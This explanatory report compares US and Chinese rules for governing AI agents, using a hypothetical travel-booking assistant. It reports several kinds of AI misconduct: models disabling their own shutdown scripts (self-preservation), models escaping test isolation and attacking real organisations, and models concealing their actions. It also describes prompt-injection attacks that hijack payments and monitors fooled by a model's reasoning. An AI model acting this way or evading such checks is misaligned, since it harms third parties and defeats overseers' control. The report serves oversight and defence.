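TC260 distinguishes between an agent's short-term memory of the current conversation and a long-term store that it can search later. An agent may keep information it should have deleted, or remember it wrongly. Attackers may steal stored information or plant false information. Planted information is especially awkward because its effect can appear much later. If an agent saves false bank details from a web page in March, it could use them for a booking in June, when the page no longer exists.

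The June guide requires companies to keep sessions separate, encrypt the data the agent stores, and protect that data from tampering. A travel company also has to separate sessions within a shared household account, because a husband may not want the assistant to tell his wife about the surprise trip he asked about yesterday.

Useful records include a schedule of how long the company keeps each type of information, a log of deletions, and test results showing that details from one session do not appear in another. The company should also keep a history of changes to the long-term store. Without that history, it could find the false bank details but be unable to tell which other entries came from the same source.

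### What this means for the travel assistant

The published guidance does not specify how much the assistant may spend or exactly when it should ask permission. The company can work out reasonable answers from the four groups of risk and Singapore's factors, particularly reversibility.

#### Spending limits

A spending limit reduces the largest possible loss from hijacked payments, though it does not prevent them. Suppose a false instruction on a popular hotel page misleads the assistant in 300 customers' sessions before anyone notices. At an average of $2,000 per payment, the loss would be $600,000. A limit of $400 per customer per day would cap the first day's loss at $120,000.

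The payment system should enforce the limit. If the company only writes "never spend more than $400" in the assistant's instructions, it relies on the same model that has just been fooled. Many flights cost more than $400, so the company also needs a way for customers to approve larger purchases.

#### Confirmation before payment

In financial services, the June guide requires human review of operations involving money. It is debatable whether a travel company's payments fall under that rule and whether a customer's tap on a button counts as review. The answers greatly affect the cost. If employees had to spend two minutes checking each of the 100,000 monthly bookings in the earlier example, the work would take about 3,300 hours a month, or around 21 full-time staff.

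Asking the customer to confirm is more practical. The app should take the payee, amount, dates and cancellation terms directly from the payment order. If the assistant writes the summary, a customer could approve "Hotel Aurora, two nights" while the money goes to someone else.

Customers who have to confirm everything will soon stop reading what they confirm. The company could reduce this problem by letting the assistant reserve rooms with free cancellation without asking, and requiring confirmation only for purchases that are hard to undo. The wedding guest would then still see the arrival time before paying for the flight.

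#### Logs

The guide also requires financial services companies to make every step of a transaction traceable. The travel company could give each purchase a number and attach it to the customer's request, the pages the assistant read, its tool calls, the confirmation and the payment. If a customer disputed a charge, staff could see whether the assistant misread the request, a hotel page contained false instructions, or the customer forgot the purchase.

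The assistant should not be able to edit these logs. TC260 describes models that concealed what they had done, and a software error could also overwrite an entry. The logs don't need the full card number, and leaving it out removes one reason to steal them.

#### A way to stop it

A safer way to implement the emergency stop in TC260's practice guide would be to cut off the assistant's access to payments and tools at the gateway, which works regardless of what the model does. A button in the chat window would be a poor solution if it only sent the model a message, since some models have reportedly disabled their own shutdown scripts.

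The company probably needs two switches, one for a customer to stop a single booking and one for an employee on duty to stop all payments at once. Someone also has to deal with half-finished trips, because a customer may have a flight to Lisbon and no hotel. A timed drill that records how long it took to stop payments and how many bookings staff had to complete by hand would be better evidence than a policy statement that the company can shut the system down.

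### What companies told the OECD

The best recent information on what companies actually do comes from the Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework, in which organisations report how they follow the G7's code of conduct for advanced AI. Version 2.0 includes questions about agents. *Governing agentic AI* (Russo and Choi, 2026), a review of the latest reports for the OECD, found that 26 of the 31 reporting organisations build or deploy agents. Some have a few internal research agents, while others have put agents into thousands of product releases. Their uses include customer service, legal research, healthcare and online marketplaces.

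| Practice reported | Organisations | Share of the 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Specific ways of identifying risks from agents | 20 | 77% |
| A description of how they cover agents in risk management throughout the life cycle | 16 | 62% |
| Risk assessment of the whole system, not just the model | 8 | 31% |

The last row is the most worrying. The eight organisations look at the tools an agent can use, the data and memory it can reach, the systems it connects to, the work it supports and its wider surroundings. Most of TC260's agent risks arise in these places, so an organisation that assesses only the model could miss the false bank details in the hotel database and the forgotten permission from Friday evening.

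Reporting is voluntary, so the 31 organisations that reported are likely to be more careful than average. They also describe their own practices, which may not work well. Some may assess the whole system without having mentioned it. Even so, if only eight of 26 participants describe such an assessment, it is unlikely to be common among companies that did not report.

Lack of money is probably not the main obstacle. Russo and Choi mention a micro-enterprise that checks which connectors and tools each of its AI products can access, and what each could do without human action.

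## What developers are asked to write down

When a company checks which tools its agent can use, people outside the team benefit only if it writes down the results. Records help buyers judge a product, investigators reconstruct an accident, and new employees continue earlier work. NIST asks for documentation in all four functions of the AI RMF and leaves the format to the organisation. Chinese rules are more specific about records of training data, and they require providers to send some of their records to the authorities.

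### Records under the AI RMF

| Record | Function | What the travel company might write |
|---|---|---|
| System inventory | Govern | Every AI system it runs, including the old hotel-ranking model nobody has opened for two years |
| Responsible people | Govern | Who approves changes to the payment feature and who can switch it off |
| Intended use and limits | Map | The assistant books travel for adults and does not advise on visas |
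| Test sets, metrics and tools | Measure | Which hotel pages the team used, what it counted as a failure and which software scored the results |
| Limits of the results | Measure | The team tested in English only, so the scores may not hold for Spanish |
| Unresolved risks | Manage | What can still go wrong for customers and for firms that resell the assistant |

A company's other records depend on its inventory of AI systems, because it cannot document a system it has lost track of. In the Playbook, NIST suggests that the inventory include links to each system's documentation and source code, and the names of people to contact.

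None of these records goes to NIST, which has no power to collect them. Most have no fixed reader, but NIST wants organisations to write the record of unresolved risks with later buyers and end users in mind. The AI RMF also has no template, so two careful companies could produce files that a buyer would struggle to compare.

### NIST's draft templates for datasets and models

NIST is trying to fix the comparison problem with its "zero draft" for standards bodies. It first published an *Extended Outline* (2025), in which it mainly asked reviewers how to balance detail and flexibility in the templates, and which parts to require. The full draft, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), followed in July 2026 and contains one template for datasets and another for models.

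The dataset template has seven main fields: identity, intended use, usage rights, composition and origin, evaluation, maintenance, and governance. The model template has eight, with separate fields for design and training in place of composition and origin. Only the identity field is compulsory in either template, so a company could conform by naming its model precisely and leaving out everything else.

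The draft therefore includes default profiles, which add requirements and more detailed fields. They are stricter about datasets than about models. A provider must include a risk analysis for a dataset if earlier harm has been publicly traced to it or to a similar dataset. For a model with the same history, the analysis is only recommended. Test results for models are also recommended, while confidence intervals and outside reviews are optional. A provider that includes a risk analysis should describe the remaining risks but is not asked to name whoever accepted them.

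A stricter sector profile or a certification scheme could turn these recommendations into requirements. The word "shall" in the draft has no legal force. It marks what a company must do to truthfully claim that it follows the standard.

The draft's larger gap is that it covers models but not whole systems. NIST defines a model as its architecture and parameters, which excludes even the filters that usually ship with a language model. The travel company's supplier could fill in the model template, but the template has no place for the spending limit, the payment gateway or the confirmation screen, which the customer relies on to protect their money. A company can at least add its own fields for these. CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance* reports that this advocacy group raised the issue in its response to the 2025 outline. NIST left out whole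 systems because, it said, documentation practice at that level is less mature and it had found no principled way to include some components and exclude others. Both reasons are honest, but companies that deploy agents most need guidance on whole systems.

The advice on process is more useful to such a company. Amironesei and Dunietz recommend writing records throughout development, with partial versions at milestones, because people forget why they chose a dataset. A "documentarian" coordinates the work, while the engineers describe what they built. Managers can count documentation in performance reviews. Amironesei and Dunietz also note that staff often behave differently when they expect others to see their decisions, so keeping records may improve decisions even if few people read the records.

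ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial Zero Draft for AI Documentation* (2026) gave 16 September as the deadline for comments. NIST then plans to publish a complete version and submit it to INCITS/AI, the committee that represents the United States in SC 42, the international AI subcommittee. INCITS/AI would have to propose the project and SC 42 would have to accept it before the usual negotiations could begin. NIST would be one of many participants in those negotiations and does not expect to maintain the text. An international standard is therefore probably years away, and may be quite different from NIST's draft.

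### Chinese records of data and annotation

TC260's Framework 3.0 treats missing records as a safety risk in their own right. Its entry on unclear data sources covers developers who keep no record of their training data or take no effective steps to make sure its origin is lawful.

What a provider needs to keep depends on how it obtained the data. Under TC260-003, the 2024 document behind the current standard for generative AI, it needs:

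- a licence or other authorisation for an open-source dataset
- collection records for material it gathered itself
- a valid contract for data it bought
- a record of the user's authorisation for anything people typed into the service

The last item would affect the travel company if it wanted to train its assistant on customers' conversations. The company would have to be able to show that each customer whose conversations it used had agreed, and to find the conversations of those who had not.

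Annotators label examples or judge answers so that a model can learn from them, and their mistakes can end up in the model. CAC's binding measures on generative AI, in force since 2023, require clear annotation rules, training for annotators and sample checks of their work. TC260-003 added that companies should test annotators before they start and should not let the same person label and review items in one task. At least one reviewer has to approve every safety label. The resulting records are the annotation rules, the annotators' training and test results, and the reviewers' decisions.

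The draft practice guide by 姚, 郝 and colleagues recommends having several people label the same items and auditing the results, which reduces the influence of any one annotator's prejudices. It refers readers to two other 2025 standards, GB/T 45652 on training data and GB/T 45674 on annotation. One of the guide's notes gives the wrong number for the annotation standard, but the list in its appendix has the correct one.

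#### The security assessment report

When a provider registers a public generative AI service, it submits a security assessment report. Under TC260-003, the assessor marks each provision as met, not met or not applicable. Provisions marked as met need supporting evidence. If the provider has not met a provision but has an equally effective alternative, it explains the alternative and proves that it works. When a provider assesses itself, at least three responsible people sign the report, including its legal representative.

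The other attachments to the filing are usually the service agreement with users, the annotation rules, the list of blocked keywords and the test questions. An official can therefore check whether a pass rate came from easy questions, which a reader of an American company's published score often cannot do.

The training data and the evidence of its origin normally stay with the company, but the company must explain to inspectors the data's sources, scale and types, the annotation rules, and how the algorithm works.

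| Record | Reader under NIST's texts | Reader in China |
|---|---|---|
| Sources of training data | The company, with a public summary if it follows the zero draft | The company, and inspectors on request |
| Annotation rules | The company | The authority, with the filing |
| Test questions | The company | The authority, with the filing |
| Test results | The company, with a public summary recommended | The authority, in the assessment report |
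| Remaining risks | Buyers and users | The authority, where a provision is not met |
| Names of responsible people | The company | The authority, as signatures on the report |

The report gives a verdict on every provision, so a company cannot quietly skip an awkward one. But it covers only the risks the standard lists, and hijacked payments are not among them. Customers do not get to read the report, so it does not help them directly.

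### One entry, written two ways

Suppose the travel company has tested whether hidden text on a hotel page can make its assistant pay a stranger. It could record the outcome like this:

> **Hijacked payments.** We tested the assistant extensively against malicious web content, and it performed well. We have robust safeguards and continue to monitor new threats.

Or it could write this about the same tests:

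> **Hijacked payments.** On 3 November 2026 the test team showed version 2.3 of the assistant 1,000 hotel pages with hidden instructions to pay another account. The assistant's engineers had not seen the pages. The assistant sent 7 payments to the wrong account (0.7%, with a 95% interval of 0.3% to 1.4%), which is above the 0.5% limit we set in September. Six of the seven failures came from text hidden in photo captions. We then added a check of the payee's account at the payment gateway. In a second test, on 1,000 new pages, no payments went to the wrong account, so the rate is probably now below 0.3%. Neither test covered a criminal who changes a real hotel's bank details in our database. The daily limit caps that loss at $400 unless the customer approves a larger payment. Ruth Lindqvist, head of payments, accepted this risk on 9 November. We will repeat the test when the language model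 changes, and by 9 February 2027 at the latest.

Nobody could prove the vague entry wrong, because it would have been equally true after the failed test and after the successful one. The detailed entry gives a bank enough information to build its own 1,000 pages and see whether it gets a similar result. The bank could also ask Lindqvist why she accepted the risk from the hotel database, and it might disagree with her.

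The date of the limit also matters. The company set 0.5% in September, so a reader knows that it didn't choose the number to fit November's result. The detailed entry is still only about 170 words long, and the team would have had all the information that day.

### How records go wrong

#### Boilerplate

A vague entry is boilerplate that would suit almost any product. Companies like boilerplate because lawyers have approved it and it lets them avoid admitting anything. Templates can make the problem worse, since an employee with forty fields to fill in will copy text that was accepted last time. A simple check is to replace the product's name with a competitor's, and if the entry still reads well, it contains nothing specific to the product.

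#### Selective results

A record can mislead even if every sentence in it is accurate. If the travel company reported only the second test, readers would not learn that the assistant had missed its limit six days before Lindqvist signed, or that the safety of payments now depends on one check at the gateway. Reporting every run would solve this problem, as it would for repeated attempts at the Chinese pass rates.

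Choosing a convenient kind of evidence has a similar effect. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, by the evaluator METR, criticised part of the risk report that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, issued in February 2026. Anthropic's report drew on a staff survey, but METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such survey questions. METR also thought Anthropic's argument missed the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it completely.

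#### Files that describe an old system

Language models change often, and a supplier may update one without the deployer doing anything. The detailed entry for version 2.3 of an assistant would then no longer match how the assistant behaves. In the zero draft, the documentation has its own version number, separate from the model's, and a file that covers the period after release should show the date of its last update. The practice guide by 姚, 郝 and colleagues calls for new security tests every year and whenever monitoring finds a small change in risk. A year is a long time for a product like this, so the company would do better to link each record to a specific model version and treat it as expired when the version changes.

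Safeguards can also fail while the record continues to list them. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on a security blog, describes how Anthropic worsened an earlier rating for chemical and biological risks after it disclosed a gap in one of its classifiers. The company had taken eleven months to notice the gap. Recording when someone last confirmed that a safeguard was working would at least show how old the assurance is.

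Companies can also delete records too early. Under the Chinese practice guide, a company retiring a system should destroy the model files, training data and user data beyond recovery, and keep only what it needs for a stated period. This protects privacy, but the travel company should keep records of its test results and decisions for at least as long as a customer can dispute a payment.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

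Anthropic's August 2026 report is a good test of how much an outsider can learn from a company's own account, because METR later compared the public version with a private one. The public version, *Risk Report* (2026), is 186 pages long. It divides its argument about misalignment, meaning models that pursue aims their makers did not intend, into eight numbered claims with a list of limitations, so critics can challenge one claim at a time. The blogger thezvi, who had been sceptical of such reports, concluded in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company had revealed alarming facts it was not obliged to disclose, but added the condition that it had not left out the worst.

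The trouble was in the section on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Faster research matters for safety because it leaves less time to find and fix problems in each model. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that the company wrote publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast.

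Anthropic was less certain in the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's central estimate was just below two, and that it thought this was more likely too high than too low. But it also thought a true figure above two was plausible. METR calculated from one of the private report's leading indicators that research was going 1.97 times as fast, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

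The public sentence was consistent with the private estimate, but it was misleading because it stated definitely that the company had not reached the line, when the estimate was uncertain and close to it. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" (quoted in Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

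The factor of two was important because Anthropic uses it in its safety policy. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the company reaches a threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The understatement therefore made the early warning less clear without overturning the report's main conclusion.

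In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast that month as between March 2024 and October 2025. The team was not unanimous, and it would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. Readers cannot settle the matter themselves because, according to METR, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative.

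#### Anthropic's position

Anthropic told METR that the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the company's safety policy, wrote on X that he agreed with many of METR's conclusions. He said that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research but that it was hard to say by how much. Brinsa reports that McCandlish also accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them because the details were commercially sensitive and could help rivals go faster.

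Early in November, Anthropic wrote in a filing for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, had already read the evidence as showing that Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

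### What to publish and what to hold back

Anthropic's argument for secrecy is reasonable for methods but much weaker for an overall estimate. If a redacted chart showed which research tasks AI now does well and how the company set it up to do them, publishing it could speed up every competitor, which is the danger the report was about. But rivals would have learned almost nothing from "probably just under two, possibly over", which was the most important fact in the section for the public.

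Publishing details raises a similar but smaller security problem. The travel company's detailed entry mentions photo captions, a trick criminals could try on other travel assistants that lack the gateway check. Amironesei and Dunietz acknowledge that evaluation results can help attackers as well as buyers, and expect internal records to be fuller than public ones. Users could likewise work around China's keyword lists if CAC published them.

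A trusted outsider with access to the full record can reduce this conflict if the terms are good enough. In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes reviewed another part of the August report for METR (*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). They worked only from Anthropic's internal version, and the company could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. A reviewer in that position can find a flaw in the argument but will probably not discover a missing fact. For the November assessment, METR interviewed staff, had about eleven weeks of access to internal data, and had the right to disclose that redactions had affected its findings. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

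That table is worth copying because readers can judge a conclusion better when they know what kind of evidence is missing. METR still thought readers had to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal.

A team of evaluators is unlikely to spend eleven weeks on the travel company, but the bank that processes its payments has good reason to read the file. The company could give the bank the whole entry under a confidentiality agreement. On its website, it could publish the limit, both test results, the untested attack on the hotel database and Lindqvist's job title. It could leave out the photo captions until other travel firms have had time to fix the same weakness.

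## Monitoring after release and reporting incidents

The travel company's entry on hijacked payments describes one version of its assistant during one week in November. By February, the supplier may have changed the language model, criminals may have found a new trick, and customers may be making requests nobody tested, such as trips for children travelling alone. The company will notice these changes only if it keeps measuring after launch. It also needs to decide in advance whom to tell when something goes wrong.

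### What to watch

Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a NIST report numbered AI 800-4, sort monitoring into six categories. The travel company could use them as follows:

| Category | Question | What the company might count |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Bookings with the wrong date or airport |
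| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Failed payments and outages at the hotel database |
| Human factors | Is the system clear to people, and of high quality? | Customers who confirm a purchase within one second |
| Security | Is it secure against attacks and misuse? | Payments to accounts the company has never paid before, and purchases with stolen cards |
| Compliance | Does it follow the relevant rules? | Requests to delete personal data that are overdue |
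| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Rooms the assistant reserves and then cancels |

Small changes in an error rate take time to detect. In the earlier example, the assistant got one booking in 500 wrong, or about 200 of its 100,000 bookings a month. Suppose an update raises the rate to one in 400, or 250 errors a month. Chance usually moves the monthly total by only about 14 (the square root of 200), so the increase would stand out. On a single day, however, the company would expect about eight errors instead of seven, so a normal first day after an update rules out a disaster but not a modest decline.

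Complaints arrive even later. A customer who books in March for August may not notice the wrong airport until August, and some customers will buy another ticket without telling anyone. Staff can find errors sooner by checking a random sample of bookings every week.

Before an update, the company can rerun its November tests on the new version, then release it to 2% of customers while keeping the old version ready. This limits the damage from a bad update, but those customers make only about 2,000 bookings a month, so the trial would reveal only large changes.

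### Monitoring, appeals and shutdown in the AI RMF

NIST covers released systems under two functions. Under one of them, Measure, an organisation monitors how the system and its components behave in production and tracks existing, unanticipated and emerging risks. It should also consider how to track risks that are hard to measure with current techniques.

Measure also covers ways for users and affected communities to report problems and appeal against outcomes. The organisation should feed these reports into its evaluation metrics. Suppose the assistant refuses refunds because it misreads fare rules. A customer needs to reach a person who can reverse the refusal, and the company should count each reversal as an error by the assistant. If staff reverse 40 of 100 appealed refusals, the assistant has probably also wrongly refused many customers who did not appeal.

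Under Manage, the organisation carries out a monitoring plan for the deployed system that covers user feedback, appeals and overrides, incident response, recovery, changes to the system and its retirement. Specific people should be responsible for replacing, disconnecting or switching off a system that behaves inconsistently with its intended use. The organisation should also have a procedure for responding to previously unknown risks. It monitors parts from other suppliers too, including pre-trained models, so the travel company cannot leave monitoring of the language model entirely to the firm that licenses it.

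NIST asks organisations to tell the relevant AI actors, including affected communities, about incidents and errors, and to document how they responded and recovered. It does not define how serious an incident has to be before it is reported, and it names no authority to receive a report. It also sets no deadline, so a company that told its customers six months later could still argue that it had followed the text.

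### Why monitoring is difficult

The AI RMF recommended monitoring plans in January 2023. In March 2026, Rao and colleagues wrote that best practices, validated methods and even common terminology for monitoring were still at an early stage. Companies trying to follow the recommendation therefore had little detailed guidance.

For AI 800-4, CAISI held three workshops in April and May 2025, with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. It also reviewed 87 papers. Two reviewers sorted the participants' remarks by theme, and CAISI sorted excerpts from the papers in the same way.

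Some difficulties affect every kind of monitoring. Organisations share too little information about data, model components and incidents, and they struggle to hire suitable staff and to keep up with fast-growing systems. Other difficulties are more specific, such as detecting gradual changes in performance, recognising deceptive behaviour, and keeping logs across infrastructure that several firms run. The travel assistant, for example, can leave records of one booking with the model supplier, the hotel database and the payment processor, and the company may be unable to match them if each firm uses its own reference number.

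Software engineers have long monitored ordinary programs automatically, but their tools cover only a small part of the monitoring an advanced AI system needs. A language model can respond promptly with a wrong answer, which a check that the server is responding would not detect, and it can give different answers to the same question. Practitioners also disagree about how often to monitor, how much to automate and how to avoid burdening users.

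AI 800-4 studies what practitioners find difficult about monitoring. It does not measure how often each difficulty leads to harm, or test any solution. The workshop participants also probably care more about monitoring than most. Their repeated requests for guidance on field studies and incident monitoring are still good evidence of demand, because they were best placed to know whether adequate guidance already existed.

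### NIST's proof about guardrails

On 9 June 2026 NIST announced a mathematical proof by one of its scientists, Apostol Vassilev, and presented it as support for continuous monitoring and updating. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2026) adapts Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem to guardrails, the rules and filters that decide which prompts an AI system may answer. Gödel showed in 1931 that a finite set of mathematical rules cannot prove every true mathematical statement.

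The argument uses a "checker", which accepts a statement only if the statement is true and comes with a proof the checker can verify. Vassilev reasons as follows:

1. A policy forbids infinitely many prompts, because an attacker can always lengthen a forbidden prompt by putting a harmless sentence in front of it.
2. Choose a number *n* and consider the statement "every program that outputs prompt *x* is longer than *n* bits". Only finitely many programs have *n* bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. The statement is therefore true of infinitely many forbidden prompts.
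3. Now write a program that searches through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs, and outputs the first *x* for which the checker accepts the statement. The program has a fixed part plus the number *n*, which takes only about log₂ *n* bits to write down. For a large *n*, the whole program is much shorter than *n* bits.
4. If the search succeeded, a short program would have output *x*, which contradicts the statement the checker had just accepted. The search can therefore never succeed.

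So no checker can verify every true statement about forbidden prompts. NIST goes further and concludes that no finite set of guardrails is robust against every adversarial prompt.

Vassilev's published proof does not quite establish that every finite filter lets some harmful prompt through. The statement the checker cannot verify is about the length of the programs that produce a prompt, and a filter can block the prompt without determining that length. A filter that refuses everything is finite and blocks every harmful prompt, but it is useless. The interesting claim is therefore that no useful filter can stop every attack, and the theorem neither defines usefulness nor shows that a useful filter must let some harmful prompt through.

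Real models also limit the length of prompts. Vassilev has a second theorem for this case, but an enormous list could in principle mark each of the finitely many possible prompts as allowed or forbidden. In practice, as he notes, there are not enough resources on Earth to test every prompt that fits in a modern model's input.

Even as NIST interprets it, the result does not show how common successful attacks are, how hard they are to find or whether monitoring would catch them. It also does not apply to errors that no attacker caused, such as a wrong airport. Experiments give stronger practical support for continuous monitoring. Vassilev cites research in which prompt attacks on agents succeeded almost every time, and in NIST's own hijacking test, attacks succeeded far more often once testers designed new ones for the model.

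His advice is sensible in any case. Organisations should keep searching for new attacks, update their guardrails against the ones they find, and plan to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. He hopes to make new attacks cost more than criminals can afford. The travel company's daily spending limit is one way to limit the damage, because it caps the loss even from an attack nobody has thought of.

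### Monitoring and emergencies in China

TC260's Framework 3.0 separates its guidelines on operating and managing AI applications from those on development, deployment and use. The company that runs a service therefore has its own responsibilities, even if another firm built the model. The framework's principle on preventing loss of control also calls for a system of laws, technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response.

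According to China Central Television's account of the framework, companies should improve their internal rules and emergency procedures so that they can discover, locate and deal with problems. The travel company may find locating a problem hardest, since a false payment could start with the model, the hotel database or a page the assistant read weeks earlier.

#### Three layers of checking

The three layers of checking that Li Yangchun described, by the company, a third party and the regulator, continue after release. He wants periodic assessments and emergency tests throughout a system's life.

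The company, an outside assessor and a regulator can each make up for weaknesses in the others' checks. The company has all the logs but may want to keep its product running. An outside assessor has less reason to play down a problem but sees mainly what the company provides. A regulator can demand records but can inspect only a fraction of services. The combination works only if the later checks go beyond reviewing the company's paperwork. If the travel company tests 1,000 hotel pages and the assessor only reads the results, nobody has checked whether the pages were too easy.

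Tang Ning, of the China Cybersecurity Industry Alliance, suggested that industry bodies pass information about incidents to security firms and the organisations that use AI. This would address one of the main difficulties described in AI 800-4, although companies may be slow to share incidents that embarrass them.

#### Emergency guidance and deadlines

TC260 released separate draft guidance on emergencies in generative AI services by December 2024 and later issued an updated version, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). The draft came a few months after an international group of experts, including the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao, called on governments to set up institutions for AI emergency preparedness.

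The binding deadlines come from general cybersecurity law. CAC's measures on reporting national cybersecurity incidents took effect on 1 November 2025 and apply to network operators in China, which include companies that run online AI services. They grade incidents at four levels, and operators have to report those in the top three:

| Who reports | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Operators of critical information infrastructure | The authority for their sector and the police | One hour |
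| Central government bodies and their affiliates | Their own department's cybersecurity office | Two hours |
| Other network operators | The provincial branch of CAC | Four hours |

An operator that does not yet know the cause can report the basic facts first and add the rest later. It also submits a full report on the cause, the damage and the lessons within 30 days of finishing its response to the incident.

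The travel company would usually have four hours to report a qualifying incident, such as a leak of personal information about more than a million people or a direct loss of more than five million yuan. The $600,000 loss from 300 hijacked payments in the earlier example would fall slightly below that financial threshold. The company might have no duty to report it under these measures, even though the same trick could work on every other travel assistant in the country.

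The CAC's 2023 measures on generative AI add duties that do not depend on a large loss. A provider that discovers illegal content has to stop generating it, correct the model and report to the authorities. It also has to offer a convenient way to complain and publish how long it takes to respond. These rules work better for bad content than for bad actions. Neither set of rules deals clearly with near misses, such as an agent trying and failing to disable its own shutdown script.

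### The test incidents of 2026

Between July and September 2026, developers and testers disclosed that AI models had entered real outside systems during tests of their cybersecurity capabilities, in one case as early as January. These incidents are a useful test of the provisions above because the harm happened before or outside ordinary use, and most of the monitoring guidance covers only ordinary use.

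The break-in at Hugging Face was the first case to become public. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, reports that Hugging Face went to the police before it knew that OpenAI's models were responsible.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the review uncovered three incidents affecting three organisations. In the most serious, a model got into a database containing several hundred rows of real data. In another, a model published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed. Anthropic later found a fourth incident.

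Britain's AI Security Institute reported a separate incident from its own tests of Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, and the actions affected real people and organisations.

#### Who knew, and when

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | The earliest known Anthropic incident takes place, and the company does not notice |
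| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an unusually automated attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible |
| 23 July | Anthropic starts its review and stops all its cybersecurity tests |
| 24 July | Anthropic identifies three incidents, the earliest from April |
| 27 July | Anthropic notifies its testing partner and starts contacting the three organisations |
| 30 July | Anthropic publishes its first account |
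| 4 August | The UK institute publishes its report |
| August | Anthropic finds the January incident while preparing records for METR |
| 9 September | Anthropic discloses the January incident |

Anthropic took about seven months to find the January incident, but it acted quickly once it started looking. The first two organisations it contacted had not noticed anything. The Record's *Anthropic says its AI hacked real-world companies in three incidents* adds that Anthropic still had not contacted the third when it published its account.

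The first review had missed a set of test runs with internet access, including the one involved in the January incident. After finding the incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million records. Software flagged 9.2 million of these for Claude to examine more closely, and Claude found no further cases of similar severity. Anthropic could run this search because it had kept the records, but keeping them gave no protection until they were reviewed.

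#### Which provisions applied

Rao and colleagues define the period after deployment as starting when a system goes into at least partial working operation, which excludes a model in a pre-release test. The monitoring plan under Manage is also for deployed systems, so a developer could follow both texts without monitoring its pre-release tests.

Other parts of the AI RMF did apply. Under Measure, the safety evaluation should consider real-time monitoring and how quickly people respond to failures. Under Manage, the provisions on unknown risks, switching off a system and telling those affected apply whether or not a product is on sale. They call for the kind of step Anthropic took when it halted its tests on the first day of the review. The company acknowledges that checking every route to the internet beforehand and watching the logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

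The three sets of tests failed for different reasons. OpenAI's models exploited an unknown flaw to escape isolation. Anthropic told its models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration at its testing partner had left the connection open. The UK institute had deliberately switched on internet access, as was its standard practice at the time. Checking the connection would have caught Anthropic's problem but not the other two, so testers also need to watch what a model does and be able to stop it.

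China's reporting deadlines would have helped little in a similar case there, because they appear to apply to the operator whose network suffers the incident, and an operator cannot report an incident it has not noticed. In Anthropic's case, a four-hour deadline for the victims would have started only when Anthropic notified them on 27 July, three days after it identified the incidents. The obvious remedy is to require the tester to tell victims within hours, but neither the AI RMF nor the Chinese measures clearly do so. Some US state laws and the European Union's AI Act have their own reporting duties.

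In a box on autonomous cyberattacks, TC260's Framework 3.0 warns that a model's faulty reasoning can turn directly into real operations when its behavioural limits, isolation and real-time monitoring are all inadequate. This fairly describes what went wrong, and it applies to tests as much as to products.

#### Monitors that believe the model

Anthropic first said that its models had attacked real systems mostly because they believed the systems were part of a simulation. It called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. In September it withdrew part of that explanation after concluding that the models had disregarded evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own statements about them.

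This supports reporting in two stages, with the facts first and the explanation later. The Chinese measures do this, but the AI RMF does not. Thirty days may still be too short for AI incidents. Anthropic's fuller assessment took nearly seven weeks from the discovery of the first three incidents, and its initial agreement with METR for an independent investigation runs for eight weeks.

The September assessment also reports that Anthropic replayed the incidents through several monitoring systems to see which would have caught them. Its new live monitors, which can block an action, caught the behaviour reliably. Another set of monitors, which read a model's written reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. Monitors should therefore give more weight to a model's actions than to its explanations.

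Better tests before release would also have helped. Anthropic's existing tests had shown no sign of misbehaviour this severe. When Anthropic later simulated part of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in roughly 30%. These rates come from an artificial setting, but they are too high for anyone to rely on the models' good behaviour alone.

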